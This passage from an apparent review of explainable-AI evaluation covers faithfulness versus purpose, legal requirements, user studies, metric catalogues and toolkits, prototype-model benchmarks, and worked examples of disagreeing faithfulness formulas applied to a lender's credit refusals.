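But both users need true information about the model, so faithfulness isn't optional in this example. The purpose only determines which errors are tolerable. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but not sufficient, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to give anyone much insight. They say the other properties an explanation needs depend on its use. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for domain experts, also treats faithfulness and stability as necessary but not enough to guarantee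 an explanation anyone can act on.

A purpose can also conflict with faithfulness. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked respondents what their explanations were for, 20 of the 34 chose increasing trust, 20 chose understanding patterns in data, 18 chose debugging and 3 chose complying with regulations. An unfaithful explanation could be very good at increasing trust, so judging an explanation by whether it serves its purpose is safe only if the purpose is legitimate.

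### Different laws, different properties

Legal duties are a good test of the purpose-first view because the people who rely on them cannot choose the property that is easiest to measure. In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examine four areas of European and partly German law: company law, data protection, product safety and product liability. They describe the requirements using the Co-12 properties and some additional properties of the process that produces explanations, and conclude that each legal basis calls for different properties.

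They ask who has a legal interest in the explanation. This might be a person who bases a decision on a model's recommendation, a person whose data the model processes, someone responsible for the model's errors, or someone who wants to bring a claim over those errors.

In company law, directors remain responsible for a decision even if a model recommended it. Germany's Federal Supreme Court requires directors who rely on outside experts to choose someone independent and qualified, disclose all necessary documents, and carefully check whether the advice is plausible. Fresz and colleagues report that legal scholars agree on applying these requirements to machine learning but dispute how anyone could check the advice of a black box. Some would accept less, such as directors learning the system's basic functions and monitoring it regularly.

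The word "plausibility" is misleading here because the director needs a faithful explanation to check whether the advice makes sense. If the method produced convincing reasons no matter what the model had done, bad advice would pass her check.

Other legal needs have little to do with faithfulness, so an evaluator who looked only at faithfulness would miss them. Someone who may later face a liability claim might need a permanent record of the decision and its explanation. A person affected by a decision might need a way to object to it, and the user of a real-time system needs the explanation immediately. Even so, when Fresz and colleagues compare current methods with the legal requirements, they single out correctness and confidence estimates as areas where the methods fall short.

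### Early tests of whether scores predict performance

If properties are stand-ins for usefulness, explanations that score better on them should help people more. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed 320 lay participants photographs with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some participants saw nothing else, and others also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images.

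Nguyen and colleagues then compared the participants' accuracy with three common scores for heatmaps. The highest correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. It was for the GradCAM method on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of mostly everyday subjects. For GradCAM on pictures of dog breeds, and for a second attribution method on both sets of pictures, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

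All three scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box that a person drew around the object. These are plausibility scores, so the result gives little evidence about whether faithfulness scores would do better.

The experiment also included a real counterpart to the random-punctuation system. One group saw heatmaps from a program that highlights the most prominent object in a picture and has no connection with the classifier. On ImageNet, this group averaged 72.1% accuracy, which was not statistically different from the 72.6% and 73.9% of the groups with genuine attributions. On dog breeds, it averaged 61.7%, significantly better than the 56.7% of one group with genuine attributions. Users can therefore do just as well with an explanation that has nothing to do with the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

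In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a stricter test with 1,150 recruits. Participants saw 15 pictures with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for new pictures without heatmaps. The three tasks involved a new version of the wolf and husky problem, two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and two species of fox that the model often confused. About 240 participants in each task passed the checks.

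The usefulness score is the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who trained without heatmaps, combined over three rounds. A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference.

| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

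After the last round of the wolf and husky task, participants who had trained with GradCAM correctly predicted the model's output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had trained without heatmaps. None of the six attribution methods helped in the fox task. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for wolves and huskies but among the most useful for leaves. This supports the purpose-first view, because no single ranking would have suited both tasks.

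Colin and colleagues also used a deletion test to score each method's faithfulness. The scores did not predict usefulness, and the relation may even have been slightly negative, though each task compared only six methods. The researchers suggest that the methods failed on foxes because a heatmap shows which part of the image the model uses but not what it detects there. Even a heatmap that correctly picks out the ears could be useless for this task, because it doesn't show whether the model is responding to their shape or their width.

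### Experiments from 2026

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that these comparisons can't isolate correctness. The heatmaps came from different methods, so they also differed in appearance and complexity, and their scores often differed only slightly. People can also recognise animals without a heatmap.

Their own experiment varied the correctness of explanations directly. They invented a rule for classifying line graphs, so that they knew exactly which stretch of each graph determined the AI's answer and the 200 participants had no prior knowledge of the task. The explanation highlighted a stretch that overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each participant saw only one level of overlap. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

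Participants predicted the AI less accurately when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, instead of making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted the AI well.

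This experiment is the best evidence here that faithfulness matters to users, because only correctness differed between the groups. It is compatible with the earlier studies, in which scores failed to predict understanding either because faithfulness doesn't help or because the scores measured it badly. Those studies could not establish which, since Colin and colleagues, for example, had to estimate correctness with a deletion test, whereas Baer and colleagues set it themselves. The experiment also suggests that small gains in correctness may not always be worth pursuing, but its comparison of 85% and 100% correctness was inconclusive, so it doesn't show that 85% is as good.

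Evidence from realistic work is less encouraging. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes without. The explanations were Shapley values, which credit each feature with the average difference it makes when added to every combination of the others. For the lender's model, these values match the attributions from removing one feature at a time, because the model's formula adds its features up. The experiment compared eight ways of representing a missing feature and kept the display otherwise identical.

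None of the eight made the participants more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard scores, including those for faithfulness and for concentrating importance on a few features, poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies.

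*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the same pattern by revealing information in stages. Participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Their accuracy could still have risen well above this level, because the AI itself was about 76% accurate and the experimenters had told them so.

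These results don't contradict those of Baer and colleagues, because the tasks differed. Baer's participants had to predict what the AI would do, whereas the fraud analysts had to judge the case correctly. A faithful explanation can show an analyst exactly why a model flagged a payment without helping her decide whether the payment was fraudulent.

Scores for counterfactual explanations have done no better, at least at predicting people's opinions. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that common metrics matched people's ratings of quality only weakly, and that the relationship varied greatly between datasets. This need not trouble someone who puts faithfulness first, because people's ratings don't test whether an explanation is true.

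### What a user's success shows

Jacovi and Goldberg's random-punctuation system would improve decisions about whether to trust an answer, but it would fail the test that Colin and colleagues used. Nobody can learn from random words how a model will respond to new inputs, and participants see no highlights when they make their predictions. The experimenters hid the explanations at that stage because an explanation that merely encoded the model's output would otherwise get a perfect score. A well-designed user study can therefore provide some evidence about faithfulness. Explanations that are faithful but unusable would also score badly. For example, participants could learn nothing from a full list of a network's parameters, even though it contains everything needed to predict the network's outputs.

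A person can pass this kind of test without understanding the model. Some participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it was using. Someone could likewise predict the lender's past decisions perfectly from years at an address instead of years in a job, if the two had been perfectly correlated. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also acknowledges that explanations which improve predictions of a model may still differ in faithfulness and in how much they help users.

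Replacing the human participants with language models makes these studies cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict another model's output without using the explanation. A high score may then reflect what the language model could have guessed from the input alone.

People who put purpose first have a strong reply, that a high faithfulness score may help nobody. Jacovi and Goldberg partly concede this by asking when a method is faithful enough to be useful, because the answer depends on the use. For the line graphs, an overlap of 70% was too low, and whether 85% is enough is unresolved. A judge deciding whether to release someone should presumably demand more faithfulness than a person choosing a film.

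An explanation should therefore have to be faithful first, with the user's purpose determining how strict that requirement is and which errors matter most. An explanation that isn't faithful enough should be rejected even if people like it, and one that is faithful enough still has to be tested to see whether it helps. The lender would first check that changing each item in the refused applicant's letter would affect its decision. It would then give the letter to people in her position and see whether they could choose a change that would get the loan approved.

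## How property sets have been used to organise evaluation

Researchers who introduce an explanation method seldom test both whether its explanations are faithful and whether they help anyone. Much of the evidence for this comes from the review that introduced the Co-12 set, in which Nauta and colleagues sorted other researchers' tests by the twelve properties. Researchers have since used lists of properties to catalogue metrics, divide up software toolkits and check a single family of models.

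### What 312 papers tested

On 4 May 2021, Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers. They removed workshop papers and tutorials, then anything that did not introduce, apply or evaluate a method for explaining a machine learning model. That left 361, of which 312 introduced a new method.

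Of those 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% measured something and 22% ran a user study. The figures add up to more than 100% because some papers both measured something and ran a user study. Only 23% of the papers with a user study, or about 5% of all 312, recruited domain experts. Some authors who measured nothing argued that their model was interpretable by design, and others offered mathematical theory instead.

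Most papers that measured any of the twelve properties covered one or two. Coherence and output-completeness were the most common, followed by correctness, compactness and covariate complexity. The counts are even less balanced in the list of automated tests, which draws on all 361 papers. About 60 papers compared explanations with what people expected them to show. Two tested whether stated confidence was accurate, two measured the effect of user feedback, and three measured how realistic a generated explanation looked. The list leaves out user studies, which can also test properties such as context and composition, so it understates the attention those properties received.

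The sample has gaps. The search looked for those three word stems in titles, so it could not find *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* or *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, although both appeared at conferences on the list. The reviewers ignored appendices, so a paper that reported its measurements only there would count as having none. The twelve conferences also did not include any on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note. The 22% figure therefore describes machine learning research and is probably too low for research on explanations as a whole.

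The review found only eight papers from 2014 and 2015, so it reports trends from 2016 onwards. Over that period, the share of papers that relied on anecdotes fell, the share that measured something rose slightly, and the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Nauta and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017, only 21% of which contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. They accept that their higher figures may partly reflect the conferences they chose.

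Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers in their sample from 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 17% proposed a new metric and 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. Another of its results was that 11% included user studies. That is half the share in the earlier review, but it does not establish a decline, because the later sample covers only three conferences and is not limited to papers that introduce a method. The language model also makes mistakes. When the researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves, their answers matched the model's on 88%.

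### A catalogue of 41 kinds of metric

Dembinsky and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, collecting metrics first and then asking which properties each one measures. A Google Scholar search for "XAI" returns over 200,000 results, so they started from existing surveys and followed the references back to the papers that first proposed each metric. They went through 1,459 articles and kept 362. These contained more than 400 metrics, many of which differed only in their settings or dataset. The researchers merged them into 41 groups.

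For each of the seven properties, the table shows how many groups fully match it and the total number of references for those groups. A group that matches two properties appears under both, and a paper can belong to several groups.

| Property | Metric groups | References |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | 18 | 318 |
| Plausibility | 12 | 202 |
| Continuity (stability) | 6 | 38 |
| Parsimony | 5 | 84 |
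| Consistency | 2 | 17 |
| Coverage | 2 | 9 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 34 |

Fidelity has many groups partly because nobody has agreed on how to measure it. Efficiency has only one because timing a program is easy. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that the number of groups does not show how well anyone can measure a property. Consistency is more worrying because they rank it just behind fidelity in importance, but it has half as many references as running time.

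The group that compares explanations with a known or human-annotated answer has 119 references, which count towards both fidelity and plausibility. They make up more than a third of the fidelity total and more than half of the plausibility total. Eight of the 41 groups have a single paper each, but others may still use them, because the catalogue counts papers that proposed a metric, not papers that used one.

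The metrics are also concentrated on some types of explanation. There are 25 groups of metrics for feature attributions, 15 for explanations that use examples, including counterfactuals, and 11 for surrogates. Only six had been applied to explanations that use higher-level concepts, such as stripes, and only two to explanations in natural language. One of those two compares the explanations of similar inputs.

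Dembinsky and colleagues think that another 15 groups could be adapted to natural language, though this would take some work. A deletion test needs a list of features ranked by importance, but a sentence such as "your income was too low for a loan of this size" names one feature and gives no ranking. An evaluator would first have to decide which parts of the input the sentence refers to. This affects anyone who wants to check a language model's explanation of its own answer. The 2025 taxonomy that adapts Co-12 into 15 characteristics for such explanations lists what to look for, but evaluators also need tests. The catalogue's last database search was in January 2025, so it does not include newer tests.

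The catalogue also sorts metrics by how much the evaluator has to interfere with the model or its data:

| What the evaluator needs to do | Metric groups | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the explanation and the input | 13 | Count the reasons in a letter |
| Also observe the model | 13 | Check that a counterfactual would get the loan approved |
| Change the input | 7 | Remove the applicant's debt and recompute her score |
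| Change the model | 6 | Replace the weights with random numbers |
| Use special data or a model with known reasoning | 2 | Compare the letter with the published formula |

A lender could apply the first 33 groups to the letters it sends. The other eight can show whether an explanation method works in general, but not how good its explanations are in a particular deployment. Every continuity metric requires changing the input or the model, so a lender that only reads its letters can't test continuity.

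Dembinsky and colleagues did not run the metrics, so an evaluator can learn from their catalogue that 18 groups relate to fidelity, but not which of those groups agree with each other.

### What the toolkits cover

Toolkits are software libraries that compute these metrics, and their categories probably influence what people test. Quantus is one of the largest. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) counts 37 metrics in it, divided into faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. Some of these categories are properties and others are kinds of test. Randomisation, for instance, is a way of checking faithfulness. Localisation metrics check whether the highlighted area falls inside a region someone has marked, so in Co-12 terms they are usually tests of coherence.

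OpenXAI is narrower. Dembinsky and colleagues list 11 metrics for it, all of which apply to feature attributions and fall under faithfulness or stability. They also list a benchmark by Belaid and colleagues that sorts 22 metrics into fidelity, fragility, stability, simplicity, stress and "other". None of the three has a category for composition, confidence, context or controllability.

In a 2023 survey, Le and colleagues used Co-12 to compare 17 toolkits. According to Monke and colleagues, the survey found that only Quantus supported time series (measurements taken over time, such as a heartbeat recording). Quantus offered only three metrics for explanations that use prototypes, all for images. Researchers working on prototypes therefore had reason to build their own tests.

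### A checklist for one family of models

Nauta and Seifert wrote their 2023 "recipe" for part-prototype classifiers, which compare patches of a picture with prototypes, or examples learned in training. For each of the twelve properties, they gathered published results and recommended further tests. Most existing metrics are designed for a separate method that explains a finished model, but in these classifiers the explanation is part of the model. Nauta and Seifert therefore treat correctness of the classification process, output-completeness and contrastivity as satisfied by design. They include contrastivity because a different classification has to come from a different combination of prototypes.

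People can be unable to follow an explanation even if it is output-complete by design, so Nauta and Seifert suggest asking them to predict the model's output from its explanation. In the HIVE study, which they cite, participants shown explanations from ProtoTree, a part-prototype model, predicted 43% of its outputs when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Participants shown GradCAM heatmaps, which are not output-complete by design, did slightly better, at 48% and 36%.

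The recipe includes results for ProtoPNet on at least eight of the properties, but they come from several studies. One study compared ProtoPNet with ProtoTree on several properties, and neither model did better on all of them. Cropping or rotating a picture changed which prototypes ProtoPNet detected, while ProtoTree's decision path stayed the same. But people who saw a set of ProtoPNet's prototypes correctly guessed the class 98% of the time, compared with 55% for ProtoTree. ProtoTree's lower score is unsurprising because its classes share prototypes, so a set of them may not point to one class. Adding results from the other studies gives a fuller profile, but a rougher one, because the researchers may have trained the models differently or used different pictures.

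### Testing what the design was supposed to guarantee

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) implemented part of the recipe in a software library, QuanProto. It has 22 metrics, 13 of them new, for five properties: output-completeness, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity and compactness. Nauta and Seifert had considered two of these properties satisfied by design.

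The two papers apply the same names to different parts of the explanation, so they do not really contradict each other. The design guarantees that the model classifies with its prototypes, but not that the pictures shown to users mark the right pixels. To test the pictures, Schlinge and colleagues drew a box around the most strongly highlighted 5% of pixels, added random noise outside the box and measured how the prototype's response changed. If the highlighted area contained everything the prototype responds to, the response should hardly change. They call this a test of output-completeness. Nauta and Seifert had also recommended testing the pictures, but listed those tests under correctness. Two evaluators could therefore find the same fault and report it under different properties.

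To assess contrastivity, Schlinge and colleagues measured whether the prototypes in an explanation respond to different places in the picture. The design requires explanations for two bird species to use different prototypes, but those prototypes can all respond to much the same patch. ProtoPNet did poorly on this test, while PIP-Net's prototypes were almost perfectly separated.

The researchers compared ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, on four image datasets. The table shows some of the results for two of them. A prototype counts as active if its response is more than a tenth of the strongest response.

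| Model | Accuracy on birds | Prototypes in the whole bird model | Active per bird picture | Active per picture of other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 16 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 3 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 71 |

Schlinge and colleagues judge PIP-Net the most interpretable overall, but which model is most compact depends on the pictures and on whether prototypes are counted in total or per picture. For birds, ProtoPool has the fewest prototypes in total, while PIP-Net uses the fewest per picture. For the other animals, PIP-Net uses by far the most per picture.

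All three models did badly when the researchers checked whether each prototype stood for one part of a bird, although PIP-Net did slightly better than the others. This result and the purity of up to 93% reported for PIP-Net can both be right, because purity is calculated from only the ten patches most similar to each prototype, while the library's measure covers all the test pictures. A prototype can match beaks in its ten best examples and several other parts elsewhere.

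Schlinge and colleagues also used the library to test a repair proposed by ProtoPNet's developers, which removes prototypes that respond to the background. It removed about 5% of the prototypes in the bird model, but the remaining ones covered the background about as much as before. These results may not carry over to the original models, because the researchers retrained all of them under a common set-up. On birds and cars, their versions of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were 5% to 10% less accurate than the originals. PIP-Net lost about 8%, mainly because the common set-up divided pictures into a 7 × 7 grid instead of 28 × 28.

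### ProtoScore and its omissions

Monke and colleagues built ProtoScore, a benchmark for models whose prototypes are whole examples, such as a complete heartbeat recording. They measured seven of the twelve properties, explained why they left out each of the others, and added two new ones. The table compares their choices with those of the recipe and QuanProto.

| Property | Recipe (2023) | QuanProto (2025) | ProtoScore (2025) |
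|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | By design, except for the pictures | No | Measured |
| Completeness | Output-completeness by design | Measured | By design |
| Consistency | Tests suggested | No | Measured |
| Continuity | Tests suggested | Measured | Measured |
| Contrastivity | By design, with further tests suggested | Measured | Measured |
| Covariate complexity | Tests suggested | Measured | Measured |
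| Compactness | Tests suggested | Measured | Measured |
| Composition | User studies suggested | No | Left out: same for all the methods |
| Confidence | Tests suggested | No | Measured |
| Context | User studies suggested | No | Left out: needs users |
| Coherence | Annotated data or user studies suggested | No | Left out: needs users |
| Controllability | Interactive tools suggested | No | Left out: the explanations are static |

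Only continuity, covariate complexity and compactness have the same status in all three columns. Correctness and completeness vary partly because the researchers define the tests differently. ProtoScore measures correctness by how often the model makes the same prediction for an input and the prototype that represents it. Nauta and colleagues list agreement between outputs as a test of output-completeness, a property that Monke and colleagues consider satisfied by design.

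Their reason for omitting coherence is also questionable. They say nobody can evaluate it automatically, but about 60 papers in the earlier review did so by comparing explanations with human annotations. A better reason might be that such annotations are often unavailable for time series.

The first of the new properties, input completeness, is the share of clusters in the data that have a prototype near their centre. A set of heartbeat prototypes that left out one common kind of abnormal beat would score lower. The other, cohesion of latent space, is how cleanly the model's internal representation separates the data into clusters. Monke and colleagues include it because the prototypes come from that representation. Cohesion describes the model more than the explanation, so it would probably fail Dembinsky and colleagues' requirement that a property belong to the explanation.

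Monke and colleagues compared two prototype methods, MAP and MSP, by training five models with each on a set of heartbeat recordings. All scores run from 0 to 1. MSP scored 0.86 to 1.00 for correctness, against 0.69 to 0.88 for MAP. But four of the five MSP models scored zero for input completeness, while MAP scored 0.57 to 0.80. MSP's prototypes usually led to the same prediction as the recordings they stood for, but they were too far from the centres of the clusters to count as typical. Someone checking individual decisions might prefer MSP, while MAP would be better for an overview of the data. The benchmark also averages all nine scores, which puts MAP ahead and hides this difference.

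### Three tests for five properties

*EXCODER* (2026) applies Co-12 to models that classify recordings of welding, machine vibrations and heartbeats. It converts each recording into a sequence of tokens, each representing 25 time steps, and compares explanations based on these tokens with explanations based on the raw measurements. It uses three tests from the review by Nauta and colleagues. The first deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest, the second compares explanations of models trained from five random starting points, and the third measures agreement between explanation methods.

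The paper lists five properties as covered by these tests: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. Deletion can provide evidence about both correctness and completeness, so the tests cover four of the five. The paper reports no separate test of continuity, which would require slightly changing a recording and comparing the explanations. Co-12 treats comparison across different training runs as a test of consistency.

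The deletion results varied with the data. On heartbeats, the best combination of model and explanation method beat random deletion by 0.21, on a scale based on the model's classification performance. On machine vibrations, the largest advantage was 0.08, and many combinations did no better than random deletion. Explanation methods tended to agree with each other more on some of the token-based models. On heartbeats, for example, agreement was 0.87 to 0.90 for the simpler token-based networks and about 0.70 for models that used the raw data. LIME's explanations changed least between training runs.

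*EXCODER* also introduced a metric called similar subsequence accuracy. It takes the stretch of a recording that an explanation marks as most important, finds training recordings with the same tokens in the same position, and counts how many belong to the same class. LIME scored best on this too. *EXCODER* links the metric to correctness, but a high score shows only that the stretch is typical of the class. An explanation could score highly by highlighting a typical pattern that the model had ignored.

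### How much of the set anyone applies

None of these evaluations measured all twelve properties. The recipe covers all twelve, but it is a review with advice. ProtoScore measured seven and QuanProto five, still far more than the one or two that were usual in the 312-paper sample. Some omissions are reasonable. Comparing methods on composition reveals nothing if they all present their explanations in the same format, and a static explanation gives the user nothing to control. When evaluators state such reasons, as Monke and colleagues do, readers can at least distinguish properties that a method satisfies from those that nobody tested.

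Covering the remaining properties would take a lot of work, because an evaluator would have to retrain models to test consistency, find annotated data for coherence and recruit suitable users for context. Context is the hardest property to justify leaving out, because it concerns whether the explanation is useful to the person who receives it.

People who use explanation methods in their work seem to be even further from applying a full set of properties. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number had difficulty explaining results to end users. Twelve had used quantitative metrics, 13 had relied on sanity checks and four had run a user study. Even so, 26 said that the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

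The respondents mostly chose their explanation methods for convenience. Eighteen cited ease of implementation or good documentation and 16 cited popularity, while only ten cited rigorous research. If they choose tests the same way, they will probably measure whatever a toolkit makes easy to measure. A lender that relied on Quantus could score its attributions for faithfulness and complexity, but it would still have to ask applicants whether they could use its letters.

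## Whether each property is a single measurable quantity

The lender would have to pick one of many metrics to score its attributions for faithfulness. Using a profile of properties means assuming that this choice matters little, because all the metrics for a property measure the same thing, some better than others. Faithfulness is a good test of that assumption because it has more metrics than any other property and many evaluators would check it first. If two well-defined metrics rank the same explanations in opposite orders, the lender needs to know whether one of them is wrong or they measure different things.

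### Three formulas for faithfulness

Two common formulas come from *ERASER* and apply to rationales. If f(x) is the model's score for the output being explained and R is the rationale, then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the evaluator removes the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the evaluator keeps only the rationale, so lower is better, despite the name. Evaluators can apply both formulas to a feature attribution by treating its top features as the rationale, but they have to choose how many features to include. *ERASER* either uses the average length of the rationales that people marked or averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text.

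A third formula, infidelity, applies to attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as:

infidelity = average of (E(x) · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here, I is the list of amounts the evaluator subtracts from the features. E(x) · I is the change in score that the attributions predict, calculated by multiplying each attribution by the amount subtracted from its feature and adding the results. The square brackets contain the actual change. The average is over every I the evaluator chooses to try, and a perfect result is zero.

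### A model on which the formulas disagree

Suppose a model has three features and computes:

score = 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.3 × c

The first term uses whichever of a and b is larger. All three features are 1, so the score is 0.9. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Features a and b are redundant, like the two salary fields in an earlier example, so removing only one of them doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 0.6.

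| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| {a, c} | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

The rationale {a, b} is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because removing it takes away both copies, but {a, c} is more faithful by sufficiency, because one copy and c are enough to produce the full score. Both results follow exactly from the model's formula.

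Infidelity gives a third answer. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the score falls by 0 for a, 0 for b and 0.3 for c. The attribution (0, 0, 0.3) predicts all three changes perfectly, so its infidelity is zero. Yet it gives no importance to a or b, which together supply two-thirds of the score. The Shapley values, which also reflect joint removals, are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). Which attribution is better depends on how many features the evaluator removes at once:

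| Attribution for a, b and c | Infidelity, removing one feature | Infidelity, removing two | Infidelity, removing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.3) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which the evaluator's choice of changes to the input determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity. If she makes tiny changes to single features, it is the gradient. If she removes features one at a time, it is occlusion, which records the effect of each removal. If she removes groups of features and weights the groups in a particular way, it is the Shapley values.

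Reversals also occur with real models. On five of the seven sets of texts in *ERASER*, importance scores from gradients did better on comprehensiveness and those from attention weights did better on sufficiency. Most of these gaps were small, though, and LIME beat both methods on both measures on six of the seven. The two measures can therefore both rank one method clearly first while ranking the others in different orders.

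### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that researchers should expect such reversals. They prove, with a four-feature model, that any two of these three formulas can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They then break a faithfulness criterion down into three choices:

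- the comparisons, or which altered inputs the evaluator tests against the original
- the assessment, or which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, or how the evaluator combines the results into one number

Comprehensiveness compares the score on the full input with the score on the input minus the rationale, which gives a single result. A fall in the score counts in the explanation's favour. Infidelity can involve many comparisons, and the evaluator averages their results. Here, a close match between the predicted and actual changes counts in the explanation's favour.

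Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The criteria fall into three groups, according to what each takes an explanation to claim:

| What the explanation is taken to claim | How the evaluator tests it | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| These numbers predict or track changes in the score | Change some features and compare the results with the attributions | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
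| The score depends on these features | Remove or alter them and see whether the score changes | Comprehensiveness, deletion curves, PGI |
| These features are enough to support the score | Keep or restore them, or alter only the others | Sufficiency, insertion curves, PGU |

Criteria in the same group can still disagree. For example, removing a feature that counted against the model's output raises the model's score for that output. This lowers the explanation's comprehensiveness but raises its PGI, a metric from the OpenXAI toolkit that ignores the direction of the change.

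This disagreement could arise because researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness, because they share a concept but fill in its details differently, or because they measure the same quantity with instruments that make different errors. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second reason. An explanation is accurate only relative to a definite claim, and a list of features does not specify one. "Income and debt" could mean that the decision depended on income and debt, or that income and debt alone would have produced it. Requiring an explanation to be accurate about the model does not determine which claim was meant, so that has to be decided by the explanation's purpose.

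This argument is convincing for the eight criteria, but partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues selected them. Their scheme includes only criteria that compare the model's scores for different inputs. It excludes tests that retrain or alter the model, as well as the view that an explanation should describe the model's internal steps. By all eight criteria, an explanation of the lender's original formula would therefore be just as faithful to the rewritten formula, which reaches the same scores by different steps. An engineer who wants to know the steps would reject the concept of faithfulness behind these criteria, not just its details. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this by limiting their conclusion to the kinds of measure they examined.

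### What a credit denial notice settles

A real example can show how many of the details an explanation's purpose settles. Shanklin and colleagues use the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The official interpretation requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored, which amounts to requiring faithfulness. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to choose the reasons.

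Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed one method in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to ranking possible notices by a version of faithfulness correlation, and ask whether the setting justifies two of the method's choices.

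Using a reference applicant close to the standard for approval has good support. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and it is also meant to teach her where she fell short. The regulator's first example of an acceptable method compares her with applicants who only just passed. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every feature.

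The invented lender's refused applicant, with her £30,000 income, two years in the job and £10,000 debt, shows why this matters. The table divides the gap between her score of 5 and each reference applicant's score:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Years in job | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns £40,000, three years in job, owes £10,000 | 8 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Earns £60,000, ten years in job, owes nothing | 22 | −6 | −8 | −3 |

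Her main reason for refusal is income in the first row and time in the job in the second. Only the first row adds up to the three points she needed.

Even so, the setting does not fully determine the reference. An applicant who earns £30,000, has five years in the job and owes £10,000 also scores exactly 8, and time in the job is the only reason when he is the comparison. The lender would need a further rule, such as averaging everyone who just passed. The law does not require the approval standard as the reference either, since the regulator's second example compares the applicant with all applicants.

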